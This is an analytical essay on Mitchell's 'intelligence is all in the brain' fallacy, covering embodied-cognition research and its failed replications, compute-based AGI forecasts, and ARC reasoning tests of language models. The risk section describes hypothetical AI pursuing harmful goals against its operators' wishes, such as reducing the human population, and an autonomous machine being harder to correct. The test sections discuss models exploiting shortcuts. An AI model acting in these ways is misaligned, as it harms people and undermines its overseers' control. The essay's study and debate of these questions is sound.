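# Melanie Mitchell's "intelligence is all in the brain" fallacy and the place of the body in AI forecasts

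## The 2021 paper and the case that intelligence needs a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on whether physical tasks, such as cooking or plumbing, also count. Researchers and companies publish estimates, called timelines, of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, usually as a probability by a given date. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argued that overconfident predictions of this kind come from four fallacies about intelligence. The last is that "intelligence is all in the brain". It rests on the disembodiment assumption, which is that something can be intelligent without having a body.

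Whether intelligence needs a body affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The best-known AI systems of the 2020s are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and then usually receive further training in conversation, reasoning and tool use. They have no limbs and no bodily needs such as hunger. If intelligence depends on such things, forecasts that leave them out will probably predict AGI too early. Otherwise, bodies matter for robotics but have little effect on when AGI arrives.

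### Springs, winters and four fallacies

Mitchell set out to explain why AI has gone through several "springs" of bold prediction and heavy investment, followed by "winters" of disappointment and lost funding. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Two years later Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the 1970s Britain and the United States cut funding sharply after very negative government reviews. The 1980s brought expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists and tended to fail in situations the rules did not cover. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words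 "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Her paper opens with a more recent disappointment, the self-driving cars that several manufacturers had promised for 2020.

Her explanation is that people, including experts, keep misjudging what intelligence consists of. They treat success at one narrow task, such as chess, as a first step on a continuum towards general intelligence. They expect tasks that are easy or hard for humans to be the same for machines, when the reverse is often true. They describe programs with words for human mental activity, such as "read" and "understand", and this influences their judgement of what the programs can do. They also assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain.

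The mistake about easy and hard things is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers could reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers far more easily than they could acquire a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold the results of a billion years of experience, and deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top that works only because the older knowledge supports it. This partly supports the claim that intelligence needs a body. But the paradox is also evidence against that claim, because if a computer can play championship chess and cannot cross a room, then at least some of what people count as intelligence can exist without bodily skill.

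### The fourth fallacy, step by step

Mitchell begins with the information-processing model of the mind, which took hold in psychology in the middle of the twentieth century. This model treats the mind as a kind of computer that takes in, stores, processes and outputs information. The body supplies the input through the senses and carries out the output as behaviour. In this model, everything in between happens in the brain and could in principle run somewhere else. Mitchell notes an extreme corollary, that people will one day "upload" their minds to computers.

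Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned this picture into a founding principle of AI. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system, roughly a digital computer, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If manipulating symbols is sufficient for intelligence, then intelligence does not also require a body. The psychologist Arthur Glenberg, in *Few Believe the World is Flat*, rejects the hypothesis but grants that it solved a real puzzle, how human thought and a computer's calculations could be the same sort of thing. It did so by treating both as operations on abstract symbols, cut off from perception and action.

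In Mitchell's view, the assumption survived when neural networks displaced the symbolic approach. The designers of neural networks took inspiration from the brain but again left out the rest of the organism. She compares today's deep networks to a brain in a vat because they passively take in data and output instructions, without a body through which to act on the world. She considers robots and self-driving cars only partial exceptions because the physical feedback they receive is so limited. The assumption easily leads to the idea that human-level AI needs only the right software and hardware as powerful as the brain, which she illustrates with Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the brain's computing power.

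Mitchell contrasts this with embodied cognition, a family of views on which thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. She takes her definition from the psychologist Rebecca Fincher-Kiefer, who holds that conceptual knowledge depends on the body and that perception, action and emotion are inseparable from thought. She draws on Mark Johnson, a philosopher whom she describes as a psychologist, for the history of a research programme that has gathered converging evidence since the mid-1970s. Some of the evidence comes from neuroscience, where the brain structures that control cognition have been found to be richly linked to those that control sensing and moving, and abstract thinking appears to use body-based "maps" in the brain. "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition," as the neuroscientist Don Tucker put it. Mitchell also cites the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou for the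 claim that many abstract concepts, perhaps all, rest on internal models of a physical kind, and George Lakoff and Mark Johnson for the physical metaphors in everyday language, such as prices rising and the future lying ahead.

One example of this evidence comes from sign language. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of the 97 registered signs for time in Uruguayan Sign Language. Signs for notions such as "today" and "future" used the front-to-back axis more often than the other two axes of space, which fits people's experience of facing the way they walk.

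Finally, Mitchell holds that emotions, and the irrational biases that come with a social life, are key to what makes intelligence possible, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality" separable from them. She cites no study for this, although her case against Nick Bostrom's and Stuart Russell's scenarios of a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal depends on it.

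### Four claims under one word

"Embodied" covers several different claims in this argument, and a reader can accept one and reject another. Psychologists have made similar complaints about the wider literature on embodiment. Goldinger, Papesh and colleagues (2016) judged that literature's basic principles either unacceptably vague or not new.

Nearly all the evidence Mitchell cites bears on the claim that human concepts are built from bodily experience, and it is fairly varied. It is less clear that this evidence counts against intelligence being "all in the brain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) defines cognition as embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain play a significant role in it, either as a cause of thinking or as part of what thinking physically consists of. One imaging study that Glenberg describes found that when people hear "lick",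 "pick" or "kick", the areas of motor cortex that control the mouth, the hand or the leg become active. Motor cortex is in the brain, so the result shows that thinking uses brain tissue which also serves movement, but it does not show that the leg contributes anything.

The claim that a mind must learn by acting is about development. Mitchell cites developmental psychology as a source of support but doesn't describe any of it. In one experiment, researchers gave some three-month-old infants, who normally can't grasp things, Velcro mittens that let them control a toy by swiping at it. The infants then watched a mittened hand reach repeatedly for one toy until they lost interest. Those who had used the mittens looked much longer when the hand reached for a different toy than when it took a new path to the old one. Infants without that experience showed no such preference. Glenberg infers that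 the infants understood the goal of the action because they could perform it themselves. In another study he reports, students who held and tilted spinning bicycle wheels improved on a test about angular momentum, while partners who only watched did not. Both results show that acting helps human beings learn, but they don't establish that acting requires a body. AlphaGo, the Go program that Mitchell discusses under a different fallacy, learned in large part by playing against itself. It made moves and experienced their consequences, though its world consisted only of a board and stones.

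To support the claim that emotion and drives are part of intelligence, Glenberg offers an experiment with women who were having cosmetic Botox injections in the muscle used for frowning. After the injection, they read sentences about sad and angry situations more slowly than before, but read happy ones at the same speed. A part of the body outside the brain seems to matter here, but a delay in reading certain sentences is far from showing that a system without feelings could not plan or reason.

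The claim that *any* intelligence needs a body would, if true, rule out AGI in a data centre. Studies of humans cannot establish it, because they cover only one kind of mind, which evolved in bodies. It would need a general argument, and the nearest candidate concerns grounding, the connection of words or concepts to perception and action in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. The definition of every unknown sign consists of more unknown signs, so the learner never reaches any meaning. If he is right, the same holds for any closed system of symbols, including a computer's. But such a system would need only a link to the world, which a camera might provide. Some psychologists also think that language can provide grounding indirectly. Körner and colleagues point out that someone who has seen horses and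 stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. That person, however, begins with some concepts already grounded in experience.

Mitchell's conclusion is more careful than her heading. A fallacy is ordinarily a piece of reasoning that fails, but she concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense can be separated from one another in an intelligent system, and she lists the question among those still open at the end of the paper. Her argument therefore supports the view that nobody has shown the disembodiment assumption to be true, which is weaker than showing it to be false. This still helps her case against overconfidence, because someone who puts a firm date on human-level AI while taking an unproven premise for granted is overconfident even if the premise turns out to be correct. However, her argument doesn't show how far the date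 should move.

### How the psychology has fared

Mitchell wrote as though the evidence for embodied cognition were accumulating steadily, but in the same year one of the field's best-known experiments failed a large test.

Glenberg and Michael Kaschak had published the experiment in 2002. Participants read sentences and judged whether they made sense. Some described a transfer towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others a transfer away ("You handed Art the pen"). To answer, participants released a central button and pressed another one, either nearer to the body or farther from it. If people understand a sentence by simulating the action in their motor system, a sentence about receiving a pen should speed up a movement towards the body and slow down a movement away. The results fitted this prediction. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, a match between the two directions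 had an effect of 155 milliseconds, just under 9 per cent of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect, and by April 2022 the original article had more than 2,700 citations.

Doubts had grown in the meantime, partly because Megan Papesh had failed to produce the effect in eight of nine experiments. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in 18 laboratories, in which both of the original experimenters took part. The team used a later variant of the design, in which participants heard the sentences through headphones and a coloured square on the screen indicated which key to press. The team fixed its methods in advance and decided beforehand that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter,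 while one above 100 milliseconds would agree with the earlier literature. After exclusions, the team had 1,278 participants, 903 of them in laboratories that tested native English speakers.

In that larger group, people who heard a sentence about movement towards them began responding after 1,928 milliseconds on average if the response was also towards the body, and after 1,929 if it was away. For sentences about movement away from them, the averages were 1,941 and 1,942. There was no effect, and the margin of error on the estimate was about half a per cent in either direction. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect on its own.

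Körner and colleagues, including Glenberg, have replied for the embodied side, and now describe the effect as small and sensitive to timing. They cite a meta-analysis in which it was positive when people responded soon after the sentence and significantly reversed after longer delays. In the replication data from almost every laboratory, they see one cluster of participants with a positive effect and another with a negative effect. They speculate that the two groups timed their responses differently and so cancelled each other out. Another possibility is that the clusters come from the sentences used. An exploratory analysis by Morey and colleagues suggested that differences between individual sentences cause part of the unreliability. Each participant heard a given sentence in only one combination of directions, so someone whose matching condition happened to contain the sentences that get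 quick responses would appear to show the effect, and someone whose matching condition contained the slow ones would appear to show its opposite.

Cai, Qi and Fan (2025), in *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension*, still report the effect, but its direction reverses depending on whose perspective they prompted participants to take. In 2026 Winter, Kaup and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of Motor Compatibility Effects in Embodied Language Research*, announced a wider review of such experiments, citing growing doubt about whether researchers can observe the effects reliably. Even a reliable effect might mean less than it seems to, because *Sentence-based mental simulations* (2022) suggests that participants may be reacting to the last words they read, such as "to you", without simulating the whole event. An effect that vanishes or reverses with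 changes of timing and viewpoint is a poor foundation for a general theory of mind. Morey and colleagues concluded more narrowly that their result weakens confidence in similar behavioural experiments and has no clear implications for brain imaging or for experiments of other designs.

In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza raised an objection to the imaging evidence that would stand even if every experiment replicated. They argued that people understand a sentence through amodal concepts, whose format has no sensory or motor content. On this view, activity then spreads from the conceptual system into motor areas, where scanners and reaction times pick it up, so the motor system would be active without contributing to understanding. Mahon later wrote that the mind must have "something like a clutch", which lets thinking run free of the body and the world. Whether he is right matters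 a great deal for the question about AI. If human thought has a clutch, people already do a kind of disembodied thinking, though with concepts that a body may have helped to form.

Glenberg answers with experiments on the muscles and the motor system. In one, he and his co-workers used magnetic stimulation of the brain and found more electrical activity in the hand muscles while people read sentences about transfer. That result is compatible with activity spilling over. Another experiment addresses the objection more directly. Participants moved 600 beans, one at a time, from one container to another, and were then slower to understand sentences about transfer in the same direction. If the motor system played no part in comprehension, tiring it should have made no difference. The same reasoning applies to the Botox result. However, these experiments predate the failed replication, and the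 bean study uses a method from the same family that the replication put in doubt.

Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, challenges Mahon more directly. He bets that the brain has no separate store of amodal symbols. On his account, the brain thinks by reusing its systems for perception and action, and it forms abstract ideas by compressing information from several senses. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on grounded cognition treats the dispute over amodal symbols as unresolved. Barsalou prefers the word "grounded" to "embodied" because he gives physical and social surroundings as much weight as the body, and he rejects the idea that concepts reduce to sensing and moving. Most researchers in his camp, he writes, would agree that embodiment is far from sufficient to explain cognition and "may be irrelevant during much cognitive processing".

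## The forecasts and risk arguments Mitchell attacked, and the first replies

Even Barsalou allows that the body is irrelevant to much of human thinking, which gives forecasters some excuse for leaving it out. Mitchell complained that AI researchers took this irrelevance for granted. The predictions she collected varied considerably. In surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, the median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2060. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, observed that the largest networks had billions of connections where the brain has trillions, and was "sure the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell aimed the remark "No body needed!" at Joseph Carlsmith, whose report is much more careful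 than the remark suggests and discusses embodiment, though mostly in its endnotes.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He measured speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the speed required.

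He gave most weight to the "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Mitchell quotes his summary post, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, which includes the arithmetic. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

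The "functional method" starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, and scales up to the whole brain. Its results depend heavily on the model of that part. Hans Moravec's estimate for the retina, which covers only the detection of edges and motion, gives a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in detail give a range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The "limit method" uses the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts and Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. It gives an upper limit of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, if each operation in the brain uses at least that much energy. Carlsmith only briefly explored the "communication method", which compares how fast brains and computers move information.

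Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent. He called the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations. The experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and he suspected that the way he found them favoured low estimates. He stressed how little anyone knows about how brains process information. Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the only 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but at the time of the report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

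Carlsmith does not hold the view of hardware and software that Mitchell uses his estimate to illustrate. In 2020 a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the billion-dollar supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10¹⁷, so on his central estimate the necessary speed was already available, but nobody knew how to write or train the program. The sentence Mitchell quotes includes Carlsmith's warning that the right software "may be very hard to create", and he adds that his estimates, even if correct, do not imply that AI as capable as the brain will arrive soon. Training a system takes data and far more computation than running it does.

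Carlsmith's estimate leaves out the body by definition, because he treats a cognitive task as a specified relationship between a set of inputs and a set of outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. Where a task also needs something like a body, he estimates only the computation that would replace the brain's share of the work. He states that his estimates do not require brains and computers to be built alike, and an endnote to that statement lists "the brain is embodied" among the general differences between them, along with the brain's being analogue and chaotic.

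Carlsmith answers the embodied view in a longer endnote, in the version of the report published with full notes by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for. He says he has not studied the literature in depth. He accepts that the body may do some information processing of its own, and that advanced AI may have to learn by engaging with complex environments in real time, possibly through robots. He thinks neither point undermines an estimate of what the brain contributes. But if the claim is that systems without bodies cannot in principle solve software problems, compete in mathematics or review papers, "then I simply disagree", he writes, without giving an argument. He has turned out to be right about mathematics, at least. By 2026, a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten could mention in passing that AI systems win mathematics competitions.

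### How the figure became a date

In 2020, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his analysis for her own forecast, using a method called biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI and how fast the supply was growing. The forecast date is the year the supply reaches the required amount. Supply here means "effective compute", which grows when companies spend more, chips get cheaper, or better algorithms get more out of each operation.

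Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and weighted them. One guess, the lifetime anchor, is that training an AI takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations, only about ten times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Another is that it takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Cotra also estimated how much training neural networks with roughly the computing power of a brain would need if they had to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

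The lifetime anchor counts only the operations in a person's brain over those 32 years. It ignores what the person does in that time, such as falling over, handling things and watching how others react, so a year of playing with blocks counts the same as a year of lying still. Cotra also left the body out of the forecast's target, which was a program that could do the work an educated person can do remotely from a computer. That is a fair way to set aside the slow progress of robots, but it doesn't answer Mitchell, who thinks the intelligence behind desk work may itself depend on having a body.

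Cotra's central estimate fell in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander judged it about twenty years too late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 check of the forecast's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 update to it, against data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. The computation used for training had grown 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms had made it about three times as productive each year. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

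Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but they improved by about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress towards human-level AI would be slower than that, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had already criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for such quantities, which were very uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the one forecasters now consider typical.

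Mitchell had also warned of overconfidence, but she expected forecasters who ignored the body to put AGI too early. Cotra ignored the body and, on Alexander's account, put it too late. This is some evidence against Mitchell, though not a clean test. Crox could check the growth of computing power against real data, but nobody could check the estimate of how much AGI requires, since AGI did not yet exist. If AGI needs a body, that estimate would be wrong, and a system with the estimated computing power would still fall short. The LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the requirement is the hard part of such a forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander also calls Cotra's date too late by comparing it with what forecasters now expect, and they may share the assumption that the body can be ignored.

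### What a body would cost in computation

The most quantitative early reply to Mitchell was *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021), published on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The reviewer found embodied cognition reasonable and asked what it would change. The reviewer suggested that someone doing geometry may use their eyes, arms and hands so intensively that they apply more computation to the problem than their brain alone could supply. Matching a person would then take somewhat more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the reviewer thought that a further factor of 2, 10 or even 100 would make no difference in the long run. In support, the reviewer cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods built on human insight.

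A commenter thought that even a factor of 2 was far too generous, because the brain controls all movement except the simplest reflexes. Counting on one's fingers stores information outside the head, but three raised fingers add almost nothing to what the brain holds, which the commenter roughly calculated as 344 terabytes (86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, at 4 bytes per synapse). The reviewer answered that the factor of 100 was a deliberately charitable upper bound.

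A factor of 100 raises 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is still inside Carlsmith's range. If the computation needed for training rises by a factor *k*, and the supply grows by a factor *g* each year, the forecast date moves later by log *k* / log *g* years. A network that takes 100 times as much computation to run is roughly 100 times as large. Training it takes 100 times as much computation if it learns from the same amount of data, and 10,000 times as much if the data must grow in proportion to the network. The table uses the growth rates reported by Astral Codex Ten, 3.6-fold a year for computation alone and 10.7-fold with better algorithms included.

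| Extra computation for the body | Delay at 3.6-fold growth, same data | Delay at 3.6-fold growth, data grow with network | Delay at 10.7-fold growth, same data | Delay at 10.7-fold growth, data grow with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 1.0 year | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

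A seven-year delay would matter to someone who expects AGI in 2030, and the delays would be longer if growth slowed. Still, if the body only adds to the computation needed, it cannot delay AGI by generations.

However, few of the findings Mitchell cites suggest that the body matters because it does extra arithmetic. Another suggestion in the comments on the LessWrong review, that a body lets a developing mind run experiments, is closer to the embodied view. An AI could watch thousands of hours of video of toy blocks, or it could control a pair of robotic hands and be rewarded for arranging the blocks in ways it had not seen before. With hands, it can try one action, then another or none, and compare the results while everything else stays the same. The commenter called this clean information and thought it would teach cause and effect much better than watching.

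If that is right, the table is irrelevant, because extra processors cannot recover information that the training data do not contain. The delay would depend on how quickly people could collect experience with robots or build sufficiently accurate simulations, which growth in computing power only partly predicts. The commenter did not think the body had to be humanlike, or even connected to the AI in real time, so engineers could overcome this obstacle. But if intelligence also requires drives, something like hunger, fear or a wish for company, then a system without them lacks part of the necessary design, and making it 100 times larger will not add that part.

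It is also unclear what would count as a body. Fincher-Kiefer's definition, which Mitchell adopts, describes concepts as multimodal, meaning that they draw on several senses. By the time her paper appeared, OpenAI had released CLIP, a model that links images with text. Reinforcement learning programs, which act and then receive rewards, have perceptions and actions of a sort. A critic can say that such systems already meet much of the definition. Mitchell could fairly answer that she meant something richer, but her paper offers no test for what would be rich enough.

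### Superintelligence with the wrong goal

Mitchell also used the fourth fallacy against a well-known argument about AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He imagines a superintelligent system that uses up the Earth's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agrees that one could give a generally intelligent system more or less any objective, such as finding as many digits of pi as possible. He worries especially about goals that sound sensible. A climate-control system told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels might conclude that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

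Mitchell objects that the machines in these stories are superintelligent and keep the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, yet lack basic common sense. She doubts that intelligence can be separated from emotions and common sense, so in her view a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also be able to see that nobody wanted the climate fixed that way. In a 2021 episode of the Munk Debates, Russell argued that the pursuit of true AI is one of the great existential risks of the time, and Mitchell argued that it is not.

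The problem with her objection is that a system can know what people want without sharing their goals. Russell's climate system might understand that its operators would be horrified and still have lowering carbon dioxide as its only objective. The LessWrong review similarly argues that a dangerous paperclip-maker would need a fairly accurate model of the world but would not have to adopt human values. The discussion below the review gives a simpler example of a silly goal pursued intelligently, a chess program that looks many moves ahead to protect its pawns but does not try to protect its king.

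Mitchell could reply that a chess program is narrow, and that in a general intelligence, emotions and common sense can't be separated from the rest. All her evidence for this comes from humans. Even if the claim also holds for machines, that would not make them safe. People who commit atrocities have emotions, desires and common sense, and a machine with a strong sense of its own autonomy might be harder to correct than one without it.

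Her objection works better as a claim about what is likely. One participant in the discussion of the review suggested that it might be extremely difficult to build an AI that wants only paperclips, because people make the training data and it reflects their values. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. The reviewer likewise thought that systems trained on human data pick up human biases by default, and that a whole field of research is devoted to removing them. These points give Mitchell some support on risk but weaken her case about the body, because these systems absorb a good deal of human culture and prejudice without having a body.

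### A warning without a date

Mitchell quotes many forecasts in her paper but gives no year or probability of her own for human-level AI. Readers therefore cannot tell whether she expected AGI later than Cotra did or was only less certain about the timing. Some readers have recalled her speaking elsewhere of a century or more, which would put her far outside the range of the surveys she criticised.

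Mitchell's charge of overconfidence can be valid even though she offers no date of her own, but nobody can score it against events as Crox scored Cotra and Davidson. The closest her paper comes to a prediction is the remark that the cycle of AI springs and winters "is likely to continue". Nearly five years later, Astral Codex Ten was describing a giant build-out of data centres, so the next winter had not yet come. This does not show that she was wrong, because she did not say when to expect it.

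## Do language models understand without bodies? Mitchell's writing and the tests, 2022 to 2026

Mitchell's 2021 paper contained no test of whether a system without a body could be intelligent. The question became more concrete in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone could talk to such a system. Since then Mitchell has written mainly about whether LLMs understand what they read and write, and her group at the Santa Fe Institute has run experiments on how they reason.

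### Two camps and a third possibility

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) described a research community split into two camps. One believed that LLMs truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other believed that LLMs cannot understand anything, because they have no experience of the world and predicting words teaches them only the form of language. The paper illustrates the second view with the word "tickle". In this view, people know what the word means because they have bodies. An LLM can use the word and link it to other words, but that does not give it the sensation.

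In a 2022 survey, 480 researchers in natural language processing responded to the statement that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". This statement is close to the disembodiment assumption. Fifty-one per cent agreed with it and 49 per cent disagreed, even though it is only about what is possible in principle.

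Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for the first camp in a 2023 interview, saying that a network trained to predict the next word is learning "a world model", including people's hopes and motivations. The idea is that text describes the world, so knowing how the world works makes text easier to predict. For example, it is easier to continue the sentence "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" if you know something about glass and stone. Mitchell also counts Geoffrey Hinton among those who have no doubt that training on language gives a system some understanding of the world.

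However, a network may find a way to predict that is easier than understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early LLM that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Another research group noticed that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict which option was correct. When the group changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. AI researchers call relying on such cues shortcut learning. Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that much larger models could find shortcuts too subtle for people to notice, so a high score on a test designed for humans might mean little.

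They sided with neither camp. In their account, people understand things through concepts, which are compact causal models that people can form from little data. A system that succeeds by using enormous numbers of statistical correlations might have a different, nonhuman kind of understanding, better suited to some problems and worse suited to others. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, similarly propose that LLMs build their own form of understanding from their training text. *Language writ large* (2025) is more sceptical, holding that LLMs completely lack grounding in the senses and in movement, and that regularities in human language at a very large scale may explain some of the models' apparent depth.

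The idea of a second kind of understanding lends considerable support to the forecasters Mitchell had criticised. If a system with nonhuman understanding can do the work that people do with human understanding, it could reach AGI without ever knowing what a tickle feels like. Mitchell could then be right that human minds depend on bodies, but the body would still have little effect on when AGI arrives.

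### The ConceptARC puzzles

Mitchell tests for shortcuts with a set of visual puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published the original set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell worried that ARC might be too hard to be informative, so in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) they introduced easier puzzles built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". At that time even the largest language models did badly on ARC.

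Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, changed this quickly. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on one set of ARC puzzles at its high-effort setting. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, examined whether such models solve the puzzles using the ideas the puzzles are meant to test. The team gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the answer grid and the rule in words. The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text, with a number for each colour. The team then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or were wrong.

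| | Correct answers, text | Correct answers, images | Correct answers, images, able to run code | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested | about 7% |

In the last column, the models worked on text puzzles and could also run code, while people worked with images.

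In one puzzle the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and one human participant wrote exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

Most of o3's correct answers rested on the intended idea, so the study does not show that the model relies on shortcuts alone. The comparison with people is uneven because they saw pictures and had no colour numbers to exploit. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw grids of numbers. Beger and colleagues reply that others had used high scores on this numerical format to claim that models reason as humans do. That is a fair answer to those claims, but it does not establish how much of the gap between o3 and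 people comes from the format. The team also could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers.

When the puzzles are presented as images, the scores for output grids understate how often the models find the intended rule. When it could run code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and being able to run image-processing code helped o3 considerably. This is a problem with visual perception, which better image processing might solve without giving the model a body or emotions.

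### What newer models score

Beger and colleagues did not test later models. Two studies from autumn 2026 did, but neither repeated the sorting of rules, so the finding about shortcuts still applies only to the 2025 models.

In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five models on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the right grid 84 to 89 per cent of the time, MiniMax M2.5 73 per cent and Kimi K2.5 63 per cent. The researchers then set five other tasks that someone who had grasped a puzzle's rule should be able to do: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to an input. Individual models passed all five tasks on 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles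 that the team made by hand.

These figures are low partly because a model had to pass all five tests. A solver who passes each of five independent tests 90 per cent of the time will pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. The team also has no proper human score for comparison, because it did not give people the five tests. It kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it found the right grid. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they could probably have done better.

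A more telling result is that a model sometimes wrote a correct program for a puzzle and then failed another test on the same puzzle. On the 400 older puzzles, only 21 per cent of these wrong answers agreed with the model's own program, so most of them contradicted a rule the model had already programmed correctly. However, each test began in a fresh session, where the model could not see its earlier program. It had to work out the rule again each time, unlike a person who had just solved the puzzle.

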